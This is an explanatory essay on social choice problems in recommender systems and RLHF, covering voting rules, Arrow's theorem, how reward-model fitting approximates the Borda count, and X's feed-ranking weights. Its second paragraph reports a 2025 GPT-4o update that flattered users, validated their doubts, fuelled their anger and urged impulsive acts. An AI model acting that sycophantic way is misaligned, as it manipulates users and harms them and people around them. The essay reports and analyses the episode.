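# Social choice problems in recommender systems and reinforcement learning from human feedback

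## In what sense do recommenders and chatbots aggregate preferences?

Social choice theory is the study of rules that turn many people's preferences into one collective decision. Its classic subjects are elections and committee votes. In recent years computer scientists have applied it to two kinds of software that learn from large numbers of people. Recommender systems choose and order the posts, videos or products that each person sees. Chatbots run on language models, which developers train on large bodies of text and then adjust to give answers people prefer. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare answers and the developer trains the model to produce more answers like the ones they chose. A rater is anyone whose comparisons or ratings the developer uses in training, whether a paid worker or an ordinary user.

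One such adjustment was an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released on April 24 and 25, 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes part of the change to a new training signal, the thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks of ChatGPT users. Before the release, the company also tested the model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI went with the users' reactions. It began to withdraw the update on April 28. It is unclear how much the thumbs data contributed, since the company's early assessment was that several changes had combined to cause the problem. Still, the users who clicked and the few who took part in the test helped decide how the model would address everyone else.

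### Profiles, rules and outcomes

Social choice theory models such a situation as a group of people who each rank a set of options. The list of their rankings is called the preference profile. An aggregation rule maps any profile to an outcome, which may be a ranking of all the options, a single winner, or a lottery over options. In the standard terminology, used in Stanford's textbook chapter *Aggregation*, a social welfare function returns a ranking and a social choice function returns a single winner.

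The Borda count, one of the oldest voting rules, gives an option one point for every rival that a voter ranks below it. With three options, a voter's first choice gets two points, the second gets one and the last gets none. An option's Borda score is its points divided by the number of comparisons it took part in, which gives the average share of comparisons it wins against the other options. A Condorcet winner, by contrast, is an option that beats every other option in a head-to-head majority vote.

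The Condorcet winner and the Borda winner can differ even with only five voters. Suppose three people rank A first, B second and C third, while two people rank B first, C second and A third. A beats both B and C by three votes to two, so A is the Condorcet winner. But A gets six Borda points and B gets seven. The Borda count therefore picks B, which nobody ranks last, over A, which a majority ranks first and a minority ranks last.

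Sometimes no Condorcet winner exists. Suppose one voter ranks three options A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three voters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each voter's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a loop, called a Condorcet cycle. Whichever option the group picks, two of the three voters prefer the same alternative to it.

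In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) give an example in which the same 23 ballots produce three different winners under three respectable voting rules. Four voters rank the options ABC, four ACB, nine BCA, four CAB and two CBA. Under the Borda count, C wins with 25 points, ahead of B with 24 and A with 20. Instant runoff repeatedly removes the option with the fewest first places, so C is eliminated first and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. Ranked Pairs starts from the pairwise majorities. A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8. These majorities form a cycle, so the rule drops the narrowest one, A over B, and B wins.

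### What Arrow proved

One might hope for a rule that is plainly better than the rest. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow showed that a short list of modest requirements already asks too much. His theorem covers rules that turn individual rankings of three or more options into a collective ranking, and it has four conditions:

- Any profile allowed. The rule must return a proper ranking, without cycles, whatever the voters' rankings are.
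- Unanimity. If everyone prefers A to B, the collective ranking places A above B.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives. The collective order of A and B depends only on how each voter orders A and B, and never on where they put C.
- No dictator. There is no single voter whose preference between any two options settles the collective order whatever the others want.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all four conditions. Deciding every pair of options by majority vote respects unanimity and independence and has no dictator, but it fails to produce a ranking on the three-voter cycle. The Borda count always produces a ranking, possibly with ties, but it violates independence. In the 23-voter profile, it places C above B. If every voter moved A to the bottom of the ballot without changing the order of B and C, B would overtake C, 36 points to 33.

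Conitzer and colleagues draw the usual lesson from Arrow's theorem, which is that a rule based on rankings has to relax independence to avoid dictators, oligarchies and people with vetoes. The theorem does not show that collective decisions are arbitrary or that every rule has a dictator. The Borda count relaxes independence fairly mildly. Its ranking of two options may also depend on how many other options each voter places between them, and that gap can be read as weak evidence of how much the voter cares. The theorem also requires a rule to meet its conditions for every possible combination of rankings. Where opinions line up along a single axis, such as more or less cautious answers, majority cycles need not be a problem. The theorem covers only rules that use rankings alone, so it does not apply to procedures that use reliable information on how strongly people feel. *Mapping Social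 Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) calls it naive to infer that direct public input into AI systems is untenable, and argues that which conditions are worth having depends on the decision being made.

### From comparisons to a chatbot

RLHF also has a profile, a rule and an outcome, though engineers seldom use those words. The notation below follows *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), with minor changes to the symbols. RLHF starts from a reference model, usually a language model that has already learned to imitate good answers. The probability that this model gives answer y to prompt x is π₀(y | x).

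First, the developer samples two answers to the same prompt:

y, y′ ~ π₀(· | x)

Second, a rater says which of the two is better. Behind the individual judgements stands a population quantity, the probability that a randomly drawn rater prefers y to y′:

P(y ≻ y′ | x) = share of the rater population that prefers y to y′ on prompt x

The developer never observes this share directly and has only a sparse sample of comparisons.

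Third comes the reward model, a learned function r that gives every answer one score. Developers usually fit it with the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the chance of preferring one answer to another is a logistic function of the difference in score:

P(y ≻ y′ | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))))

Equal scores imply an even split, and a larger gap implies a more lopsided vote. Fitting means choosing r to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the sum below over all comparisons, where y⁺ is the answer the rater chose and y⁻ the one the rater rejected:

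Loss(r) = Σ log(1 + exp(−(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))))

The same curve can describe one person's choices. If u(y) is the utility that a person gets from answer y, the difference in scores becomes β(u(y) − u(y′)), where β measures how reliably that person chooses the answer they value more. At high β they almost always do, and at β = 0 they choose at random.

Fourth, the developer trains a new model π to earn high scores while paying a penalty for straying from the reference model:

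maximise E[r(x, y)] − (1/κ) · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The expectation runs over prompts and over the new model's answers. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) over those answers, which is zero when the two models agree and grows as they separate. The number κ is the optimisation strength. When κ is small the penalty dominates and little changes. If training reaches the true optimum, the result has a simple form:

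π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(κ · r(x, y))

Suppose 100 raters compare two answers, 60 prefer the first, and the reference model produces both equally often. The Bradley–Terry fit gives the first answer a lead of log(60/40), about 0.41. With κ = 1, the trained model gives the first answer 60% of the time, matching the vote. With κ = 5 it does so 88% of the time, and with κ = 10, 98%. The answer preferred by 40 of the raters then appears only 2% of the time, even though their preferences haven't changed.

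Whether that is a fault depends on why the raters disagreed. If all 100 share the same mild preference for the first answer and each errs 40% of the time, giving the first answer almost always is right for everybody. But it may be that 60 people firmly want the first answer and 40 firmly object to it. The data and the fitted score are the same in both cases. According to Halpern and colleagues, standard methods implicitly assume the first case, treating raters as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a common truth. This has worked well on tasks where people largely agree. Dai and Fleisig distinguish two problems that the pipeline treats as one: generalising from some judgements to new answers, and deciding between people who disagree. They find that RLHF research has focused almost entirely on generalisation.

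Preference aggregation in chatbots seems to happen when developers fit a reward model to raters' judgements. If a question has a checkable answer, this fitting is mostly estimation, and describing it as voting adds little. But when raters want different things, fitting the model settles the conflict between them by a definite rule, which under idealised conditions ranks answers by their Borda scores.

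Commercial training is more complicated than the four steps. OpenAI combines several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like an answer, and sets their relative weights, so the raters' judgments are one of several inputs. Some developers use direct preference optimisation, which fits the language model to the comparisons without a separate reward model. Others use constitutional AI, in which people write a list of principles and a model evaluates the answers against them. The disagreement then shifts to what the principles should be, and Conitzer and colleagues point out that someone must still decide who has a say in drafting them.

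### The recommender's loop

Recommenders work from engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes, replies and viewing time, and seldom ask users to compare two items. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan explains that platforms use engagement because it gives an immediate signal on every item shown. A platform may care about advertising revenue or users' long-term happiness, but neither goal helps it choose the next post to show a user.

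The loop begins with a log of past behaviour. From it the platform trains a model that predicts, for user u and post p, the probability of each possible action a. It then combines the predictions into one score and sorts the posts by it:

score(u, p) = Σ w(a) · P(a | u, p)

The sum is over the possible actions, and w(a) is the weight the platform gives to action a. The user reacts to what appears near the top, and the platform logs those reactions and uses them in the next round of training.

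X, formerly Twitter, publishes much of its ranking code, and its own description of the "For You" feed fits this formula. A model predicts engagement probabilities, and the final score is a weighted combination of them. In August 2026 Social Media Today reported the approximate weights. A like counts 0.5, a repost 1, a reply 5, and a share by copied link 20, while tapping "not interested" counts −43 and reporting a post −234. With these weights, a pleasant post with a predicted 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply scores 0.10. A provocative post with a 2% chance of a like and a 6% chance of a reply scores 0.31 and ranks above it. If there is also a 0.1% chance that the user reports the provocative post, its score falls to about 0.08, below the pleasant one. (The real system has further terms, such as recency.) Users did not vote on these weights, and platforms revise them often.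 The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* recorded at least one change to the weights soon after Twitter released an earlier version of its code in 2023.

The choice of signal matters as much as the weights. YouTube ranked videos by click-through rate until 2012, and misleading thumbnails spread until the company switched to expected watch time. X had a similar problem with replies. Its former head of product, Nikita Bier, wrote in a post quoted by 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) that angry replies had been causing people to see more of what angered them. The company then weighted predicted replies fifteen times as heavily on posts by friends, which Bier said cut such content by an order of magnitude.

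Behaviour is also doubtful evidence of what people want. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study of 715 X users that compared each person's answers to a survey of basic values with the posts in two feeds, one from the accounts they follow and one chosen by the algorithm. The algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with the user's stated values. Survey answers are imperfect evidence too, since people may value an argument they would never list among their values. But a system that treats angry replies as approval clearly misinterprets some of them.

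### How far the comparison with an election holds

Dai and Fleisig set RLHF beside the textbook election and find differences at nearly every point. Their comparison extends naturally to recommenders.

| | Election | RLHF | Recommender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who votes | A fixed electorate | Raters, who may not resemble the wider population | Everyone whose behaviour the platform logs |
| What is on the ballot | A short, fixed list | Samples from an unlimited space of prompts and answers | Items that the current ranking already shows |
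| How complete ballots are | Often a full ranking | A few pairwise comparisons per rater | Scattered reactions, many of them ambiguous |
| What comes out | One winner or a few | One scoring function, which shapes all later answers | One scoring function, which gives each user a different list |

The second and third rows weaken the analogy most. In an election, every voter can judge every candidate. In RLHF, each rater sees a tiny part of the options, each option reaches few raters, and nothing guarantees which raters judge which answers. Raters never see most of what the trained model will write, so the reward model has to generalize from rated answers to new answers, from the developer's prompts to new prompts, and from the sampled raters to everybody else. A bad result may therefore come from a poor aggregation rule or from poor generalization, and theorems about voting rules apply only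 to the first.

The feedback these systems collect is also limited in what it can express. In *Constraining Participation*, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) surveyed ChatGPT users, analysed the interface's feedback features, and concluded that these features encourage simple, frequent feedback about performance. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating can record whether an answer pleased the person who asked, but not their view that it would be wrong for someone else. On a feed, many users do not know that their actions count as votes, and a person who replies a hundred times a day leaves a hundred times as many replies in the log as one who replies once.

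The last row raises a fair objection to the whole approach, since there seems to be no collective decision if every user gets a personal feed. X's penalties for reports and blocks, for example, now fall mainly on the feed of the person who made them, which looks more like private choice than an election. The analogy to social choice is therefore weaker for recommenders than for chatbots, but it still applies because users affect one another's feeds. All users share one set of weights, and *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) notes that most recommender algorithms work by finding patterns across users, so one person's recommendations depend on what others did. Creators also respond to what users reward. Narayanan cites evidence that American politicians became less civil online because uncivil posts drew more attention, and their new style then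 reached people who had never rewarded it.

Chatbots fall between the two cases. One trained model serves everyone, but it can answer each prompt differently, and developers increasingly offer a choice of personality. Training for one personality can still affect the others. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* explains how training for an optional "Nerdy" personality unknowingly gave high rewards to metaphors about creatures. The personality accounted for only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, and a feedback loop in training carried the habit into other modes. People who never chose the personality were therefore affected by its training. This habit was harmless, but harmful traits could spread the same way.

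In an election, the voters and the citizens are normally largely the same people. For recommenders and chatbots, it helps to distinguish three groups. Raters are the people whose comparisons, ratings or clicks are used in training. Users are the people who receive the answers or the feed. Non-raters are people whom the trained system affects but whose preferences no one recorded. A person can belong to more than one group. Someone who used ChatGPT in April 2025 but never clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and was not in the test group, was both a user and a non-rater. Other non-raters never open the product. When the sycophantic GPT-4o encouraged a user's anger at a colleague, that colleague was a non-rater too. Conitzer and colleagues start from everyone an AI system will affect, whose preferences would ideally all count, and add that small children and animals would need someone to speak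 for them.

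## How does a recommender combine many users' ratings?

One user's behaviour shapes another's feed largely because platforms know too little about each person's taste. Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz (2023), in *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems*, describe an idealised starting point in which an all-knowing recommender gives every user the item they value most, and nobody's list depends on anyone else's. Real platforms fill the gaps in their knowledge with other people's behaviour, a method called collaborative filtering, so an aggregation rule produces each user's list.

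Pennock, Horvitz and Giles (2000), in *Social Choice Theory and Recommender Systems*, put this task in a form that a voting theorist would recognise. Ratings fill a table R with one row per user and one column per title, and many cells are empty. The person who needs a prediction is the active user, a. For any title j that this person has not rated, the system computes

P(a, j) = f(R)

The table of ratings serves as the preference profile, and the predictions rank the titles that the active user, the person receiving recommendations, hasn't seen. Unlike an election's voting rule, the prediction function may give some people far more say than others, and their influence may vary with the active user. GroupLens and Ringo, two systems of the mid-1990s, predicted a rating as a weighted sum of other users' ratings. Each weight was a similarity score that measured how closely a person's past ratings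 matched the active user's.

### Four conditions and a personal dictator

Pennock and colleagues ask what f could look like if it met four conditions, all of which designers had favoured in some form:

- Universal domain. The method works for every possible table and predicts a rating for any title that somebody has rated.
- Unanimity. If all other users rate j above k, the method predicts that the active user will prefer j.
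- Independence of irrelevant alternatives. The predicted order of two unseen titles depends on other people's ratings of those two and of the titles the active user has already rated, but never on a third unseen title. Opinions of *Waterworld* should not decide whether someone would prefer *Ishtar* to *The Apartment*.
- Scale invariance. The predicted order stays the same if any person's ratings all shift by a constant or stretch by a positive factor. One critic gives up to four stars and another marks out of 100, and the difference should not matter.

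They conclude that with three or more unseen titles, the only kind of method that passes is one that copies a single other user's full ranking of those titles. The system may choose whom to copy based on the titles the active user has rated, so it can pick the most similar person. Where that person has no ratings, a second person's opinions fill the gap, then a third's, in what the paper calls a "cascade of dictators".

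The proof turns the problem into Arrow's. It holds fixed everybody's ratings of the titles the active user has seen, which leaves a function from the other users' ratings of unseen titles to one ranking. By independence, the order of two unseen titles, j and k, depends only on the ratings of j and k. By scale invariance, the size of a person's gap between them cannot matter either, since stretching that person's scale can turn a gap of one point into a gap of ten. The order therefore depends only on how each person ranks the two. Arrow's theorem then applies, and the only rule it allows is a dictatorship.

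The step about gaps needs a stronger condition than the one the paper states. Pennock and colleagues require the order to stay the same when a person's whole row of ratings is stretched, but the proof stretches only the ratings of unseen titles. A system can meet the stated condition without copying any one person if it expresses each person's ratings relative to their own average and spread on the seen titles, then averages over people. Stretching a whole row leaves these relative ratings unchanged. (The system needs a fallback for people who gave all the seen titles the same rating.) The impossibility therefore holds only if the way people rate seen titles gives no information about how they use the scale elsewhere, which seems too pessimistic for most catalogues.

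A personal dictator is also less alarming than the dictator in Arrow's theorem, because each active user has a different one, chosen for similar taste. The drawback is mainly statistical: copying one neighbour ignores the information in everyone else's ratings and reproduces that neighbour's quirks in the recommendations.

### Weighted averages

The second result weakens scale invariance. Each person's ratings may still shift by a constant of their own, but any stretch must now be the same for everyone. A harsh rater and a generous one remain incomparable in level, while a two-point gap counts the same whoever reports it. Under this condition, with the other three unchanged, the system must rank titles by a weighted average:

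score(j) = Σ w(i) · R(i, j), with every w(i) ≥ 0 and at least one positive

The weights may depend on which titles the active user has seen. (The proof needs the same stronger reading as before.) Copying one person is the special case in which that person has all the weight.

Two neighbours with equal weight rate two films. The first rates film J at 5 and film K at 4, and the second rates J at 2 and K at 4. K wins by 8 points to 7. If the first neighbour had used a scale ten times as wide, J would have won by 52 to 44. Every recommender that averages ratings therefore decides how much one person's enthusiasm counts against another's.

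Pennock and colleagues also derive weighted averages from a second argument, adapted from the economist John Harsanyi. It assumes that ratings express utilities, and that if every other user gives two titles the same rating, the predictions for those titles are also the same. The prediction is then again a weighted average of the other users' ratings, but this time the weights may be negative.

Negative weights arise in practice when a system measures similarity by correlation. In the table below, Dana is the active user, and the last column gives each person's correlation with her on films A, B and C.

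| | A | B | C | D | E | Correlation with Dana |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 5 | 3 | 1 | ? | ? | |
| Omar | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 3 | −1 |
| Lena | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 | −1 |
| Ravi | 3 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 0.5 |

Everyone who has seen D and E prefers D. A common correlation method takes each person's distance from their own average (3 for all four people on the shared films), multiplies it by the correlation, adds up, divides by the total size of the correlations, and adds Dana's average:

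D: 3 + (−1 × 2 − 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 1) / 2.5 = 2.0

E: 3 + (−1 × 0 − 1 × (−1) + 0.5 × 0) / 2.5 = 3.4

The system recommends E, against the unanimous view of the other three, including the one person whose taste resembles Dana's.

Whether this is a mistake depends on the recommender's purpose. Pennock and colleagues find it hard to justify reversing a preference that everyone shares, but they also say collaborative filtering rests partly on the idea that people like what dissimilar people dislike. E is a sensible guess if Omar and Lena really are Dana's opposites, but a bad one if D is simply a better film. A committee choosing for its members could hardly defend overruling all of them, but someone predicting one person's taste should sometimes go against everyone else's. Methods that allow only positive weights never reverse a unanimous preference, but they ignore the information in users whose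 tastes are reliably opposite.

### Trust in place of similarity

A recommender can also base its weights on whom people say they trust. In *Trust-Based Recommendation Systems*, Andersen, Borgs and colleagues (2008) study a network of these trust links in which some people have voted + or − on a single item. The system must recommend +, − or 0 to everyone else.

"Trust-Based Recommendation Systems: An Axiomatic Approach" proposes five axioms for a system in which some people vote + or − and the others get recommendations based on whom they trust. Symmetry means that renaming people does not change the recommendations, and that swapping all the votes swaps all the recommendations. Positive response means that if a person whose recommendation is 0 comes to trust one more + voter, their recommendation becomes +. "Independence of irrelevant stuff" means that a person's recommendation does not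 depend on people they cannot reach through a chain of trust, or on whom the voters trust, since voters have already made up their minds. Neighbourhood consensus means that if a non-voter trusts only + voters, counting that person as a + voter does not change anyone else's recommendation. A person is said to trust group A more than group B if they receive + when A votes + and B votes −. Transitivity means that if they trust A more than B, and B more than C, they must trust A more than C.

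No system satisfies all five, although any four are compatible. The conflict lies mainly between transitivity and the independence axiom. Suppose Sam trusts u, v and w, while w trusts u, u trusts v, and v trusts w. When u votes +, v votes − and w stays silent, u reaches Sam both directly and through w, so Sam should receive +. By the same reasoning Sam trusts v more than w, and w more than u, which completes a cycle like Condorcet's. The cycle arises because a person's links count only while that person has not voted, so each comparison uses a different part of the network. (Andersen and colleagues offer this case as an illustration and use another network for the proof.)

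They resolve this by replacing transitivity with two other axioms. The first lets the system replace links to a non-voter with links to the people that non-voter trusts. Under the second, duplicating all of a person's links doesn't change the recommendation. Only one system satisfies both of these and the first four axioms. In that system, an imaginary walker starts at the person seeking advice and follows trust links at random until reaching a voter, and the system recommends whichever vote the walker is more likely to reach. With u voting + and v voting −, a walk from Sam ends at u two times in three. This too is a weighted vote, in which a voter's weight is the chance that the walk reaches them first.

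### How a minority's taste disappears

Many later systems compress the whole ratings table instead of comparing users pair by pair. Low-rank prediction assumes that a few patterns account for most tastes. Each pattern has one number for every user and one for every item, and the system adds up their products:

R̂(u, i) = σ₁ · a₁(u) · b₁(i) + … + σₖ · aₖ(u) · bₖ(i)

The numbers σ, called singular values, measure the strength of the patterns, from the strongest down. Because a pattern supplies a value for every cell, the system can fill in blanks. But it also discards any taste that only the weaker patterns described. Suppose four viewers have these interests, where 0 means none:

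| | Film A | Film B | Film C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewers 1, 2 and 3 (each) | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Viewer 4 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The table contains two patterns. The first belongs to the three like-minded viewers and has strength √(3 × (5² + 3²)), about 10.1. The second belongs to viewer 4 and has strength 5. If the system keeps only the stronger pattern, it reproduces the first three rows perfectly and turns the fourth into zeros. A system that breaks ties by popularity then recommends film A to viewer 4, who has no interest in it and likes C as much as the others like A. The compression still scores well by the usual measure, preserving 80% of the sum of squared ratings.

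Real data show related effects. *When Collaborative Filtering is not Collaborative* (2023) reports that the leading patterns found by principal component analysis, a standard way of finding the strongest patterns in data, lack information about less popular items. These patterns also tend to represent individual popular items instead of what items have in common. Weighting items differently in the analysis reduced both problems and improved the recommendations. *How Do Recommendation Models Amplify Popularity Bias?* (2024) trained three kinds of model, two of them graph-based neural recommenders, on three real datasets. The strongest pattern in the predicted scores was almost identical to item popularity, with a cosine similarity above 0.98, where 1 means the same direction.

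Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026) prove a general version of the four-viewer example in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*. In their model, a majority and a minority like entirely separate items, and the recommender keeps only patterns stronger than some threshold. The threshold represents limited exploration, since no platform can show every item to everyone. If the threshold lies above the minority's strongest pattern and below the majority's weakest, and users behave truthfully, every majority user gets their favourite item and every minority user gets a popular item they do not want.

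A few majority users can fix this by exaggerating how much they like a niche item. Suppose the threshold is 5.5 and viewer 3 pretends to like film C by rating it 4. The strength of the second pattern rises from 5 to about 5.75, so the system keeps it and recovers the whole table. Viewer 4 now gets C, and viewer 3 still gets A because its rating of 5 is higher than C's 4. Fedorova and colleagues give general sufficient conditions for this to work when a niche item's fans like nothing else. The false rating must be high enough to lift the item's pattern over the threshold, but lower than the majority users' ratings of their own favourites. Nobody then gets a worse recommendation, though minority users with other tastes still receive popular items.

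Too many helpers can undo the effect. If all three majority viewers rate C at 4, liking C looks like part of mainstream taste, so the strength of the second pattern falls to about 4.0. The system then drops the pattern and recommends film A to viewer 4 again. The helpers therefore need some coordination, and the paper gives an algorithm that finds a suitable false rating from estimates of the two groups' preferences. Platforms that profit from engagement also benefit because the protest adds activity.

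The researchers also tested the idea on Goodreads, a site where readers put books on virtual shelves. They fine-tuned a small language model on the histories of 85,238 users to recommend two out of four young-adult books. On other users, the model was at least partly right 98.8% of the time, but it almost always chose popular books over the niche ones that some readers had shelved. The researchers then altered the training data so that 80% of the users who favoured the most popular books also shelved one of ten niche books and an earlier book by one of the same authors. Before the change, the model recommended those niche books to between 7% and 58% of the readers who wanted them, depending on the author. Afterwards it recommended them to 90% to 100%, and overall accuracy changed by no more than 0.2 percentage points. The effects are large, but there were only 10 to 26 test readers per author,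 and few real campaigns could recruit 80% of mainstream users. The researchers expect smaller shares to work too, but they did not test them.

### Likes, replies and seconds as vote weights

A social feed uses weighted predictions of behaviour instead of a table of ratings. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the code that X published in August 2026, counts about sixty predictions in X's formula. Each predicted second of viewing adds 0.004 to a post's score, so a predicted minute of reading adds 0.24, as much as a 4.8% chance of a reply. For a user who both reads and argues, a post they would probably reply to can easily outrank one they would read to the end.

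These weights multiply the chance that this particular viewer will act, whereas a ballot count would tally the people who have already acted. The formula therefore doesn't support the popular claim that one report cancels 468 likes, which comes from dividing the penalty for a report by the weight of a like. Other people's actions enter a step earlier, when the platform trains the model that makes the predictions. The published weights set only the relative value of different kinds of behaviour. How much one person's history counts in predicting another's behaviour depends on the trained model and isn't listed in any configuration file.

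The exchange rate can also depend on the relationship between the reader and the post's author. X's boost for replies to friends applies to original posts when the two follow each other. In the August code, it adds 15 to the reply weight, so a predicted reply to such a post counts four times as much as usual.

Multiplying every weight by the same number doesn't change the order of posts, so only the ratios between weights matter. In 2023 a reply counted as much as 27 retweets or 54 likes, according to an analysis quoted in *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University. By August 2026 a reply counted as much as ten likes, though the two ratios are not strictly comparable because the prediction models also changed. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick recorded the penalty for "not interested" growing from 43.2 in August to 55.72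 by early December. The weight of a like rose from 0.5 to 0.708 over the same months, so the penalty fell from the equivalent of about 86 likes to 79.

X's ranking also shows how a modern system can keep the independence condition in some steps and drop it in others. The model scores each post without reference to the other candidates, so adding a post does not change the scores of the rest. Later steps deliberately make a post's score depend on the other posts. For example, the second post by the same author keeps only 62.5% of its score, which stops one person from filling the feed. Suppose a post by one author scores 0.30 and a post by another scores 0.25. If a stronger post by the first author joins the pool, the 0.30 falls to about 0.19 and the order of the original two reverses. Arrow's condition treats the new post as irrelevant to that order, but a reader who wants variety might consider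 it relevant.

### How far the axioms reach

The low-rank argument also applies to two-tower networks, in which one neural network encodes the user and another the item. Boutilier and colleagues note that one model describes both these networks and matrix factorisation: it represents users and items as points and scores each pair by how well they match. When such a system has few dimensions, rare tastes compete for them. X's ranker is a transformer that reads the viewer's recent history, and the theorems about singular values do not apply to it directly. The Goodreads experiment is more relevant to X's ranker, since the experiment's language model had no explicit low-rank step and still favoured popular books.

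Neural training generally violates the independence condition of Pennock and colleagues. New ratings of *Waterworld* change parameters that the model also uses to score *Ishtar* and *The Apartment*, so retraining can reverse the order of those two films. Their first theorem therefore does not imply that a neural recommender must copy one person. It does predict a kind of instability that designers can check for by adding or removing items, retraining the model and seeing which other recommendations change.

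Pennock and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions do not determine which neighbours to trust or what weights to use. They also concede that commercial designers may care more about predictive accuracy, but point out that a theorem covers every case, while tests cover a limited number. A larger problem is that the conditions do not protect minorities. A weighted average can give a minority's ratings no weight for every active user and still satisfy universal domain, unanimity, independence and the weaker scale condition. Protecting that minority takes a further requirement, such as the one behind bridging-based ranking, which rewards items approved by people who usually disagree.

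## Which voting rule does RLHF apply?

A platform such as X sets the weights in its ranking formula and can publish them. In RLHF, fitting the reward model applies a voting rule that nobody writes down. Given enough comparisons and a separate score for every answer, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks the answers to a prompt by Borda score, which is the average share of comparisons an answer wins against each of the others. This holds even when the raters disagree and the Bradley–Terry model describes their preferences poorly.

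### Why the fit ranks answers by Borda score

The proof below follows the short version by Halpern and colleagues. It considers one fixed prompt with n candidate answers and assumes that raters compare every pair equally often. With the logistic curve σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)), the model predicts that a share σ(r(a) − r(b)) of raters will prefer answer a to answer b.

Take a single pair first. If a share P of raters prefers a to b, and d is the gap r(a) − r(b), the average loss on that pair is

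−P · log σ(d) − (1 − P) · log(1 − σ(d))

The slope of this loss in d is σ(d) − P, the predicted share minus the recorded share. When the model predicts too few wins for a, the slope is negative, so raising a's score reduces the loss.

The score r(a) appears in n − 1 such pairs. At the best fit, no small change in r(a) can reduce the total loss, so the slopes must add up to zero:

Σ σ(r(a) − r(c)) = Σ P(a ≻ c), summing over every other answer c

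The right-hand side is a's Borda score multiplied by n − 1. The fitted model therefore predicts the correct total number of wins for each answer, even if all its pairwise predictions are wrong.

It remains to show that more wins mean a higher score. Add ½ to both sides, as if a also met itself in a comparison and drew. Since σ(0) = ½, the left-hand side becomes f(r(a)), where

f(t) = Σ σ(t − r(c)), now summing over all n answers

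The function f is the same for every answer and increases with t. Answer a therefore has a higher fitted score than answer b exactly when its total of wins, or equivalently its Borda score, is higher.

*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces the model to Zermelo's 1928 work on rating chess players, which Bradley and Terry independently rediscovered in 1952. According to Halpern and colleagues, Zermelo already had the condition that predicted wins balance recorded wins, and several later writers restated it, all assuming that the recorded preferences came from a Bradley-Terry model. Under that assumption, fitted scores, Borda scores and pairwise majorities all give the same order. *Relationships between Borda voting and Zermelo ranking* (Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues, 2009) stated the theorem in nearly its present form. *Distributional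 Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) then applied it to RLHF, where conflicts between raters routinely violate the assumption. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, a review by An and Du (2026), cites Borda as the leading example of a voting rule that developers apply unintentionally.

The theorem assumes unlimited data, so that the recorded shares match those of the whole rater population, and it assumes that each answer's score can be set independently. A real reward model is a neural network trained on a sparse sample, and it cannot raise one answer's score without moving the scores of similar answers. When scores are not independent, the fit can even violate unanimity. The theorem also requires a best fit to exist, which is not always the case. With only two answers and unanimous raters, for example, the loss keeps falling as the gap between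 the scores grows, so no finite scores are best. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the ranking still follows Borda if the developer keeps scores finite by adding a small penalty on large ones. For a commercial reward model, Borda is best read as the rule that training approximates, though it is hard to say how closely.

### A majority favourite that loses

In the five-voter profile described earlier, 60% of raters rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A. The Borda scores are 0.6 for A, 0.7 for B and 0.2 for C. A reward model fitted to these raters therefore scores B highest, although 60% of them put A first.

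Solving the balance equations gives scores of about 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C. The fitted model then makes these predictions:

| Comparison | Raters who prefer the first | Share the fitted model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 42% |
| A against C | 60% | 78% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

The totals are right for each answer, but all three pairs are wrong. No scores could get every pair right, because this profile cannot come from a Bradley–Terry model. Hamilton and colleagues describe a test for this. In a Bradley–Terry model, the loop "A beats B, B beats C, C beats A" is as likely as the reverse loop. Here the loop has probability 0.6 × 1 × 0.4 = 0.24, while the reverse loop has probability zero because nobody prefers C to B.

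If the reference model writes each answer a third of the time, training at κ = 1 raises B to 51% and A to 38%. At κ = 10, B appears about 95% of the time.

The result also depends on how often each answer is drawn as a candidate. The calculation so far treats the three answers equally, but developers draw candidates from a language model, which writes some answers more often than others. Halpern and colleagues show that each rival then counts towards the Borda score in proportion to how often it is drawn. A overtakes B if C makes up less than 20% of the candidates, so C's share decides whether A or B wins, even though no rater prefers C to B. Near-copies of an answer, or clones, can shift the result for the same reason.

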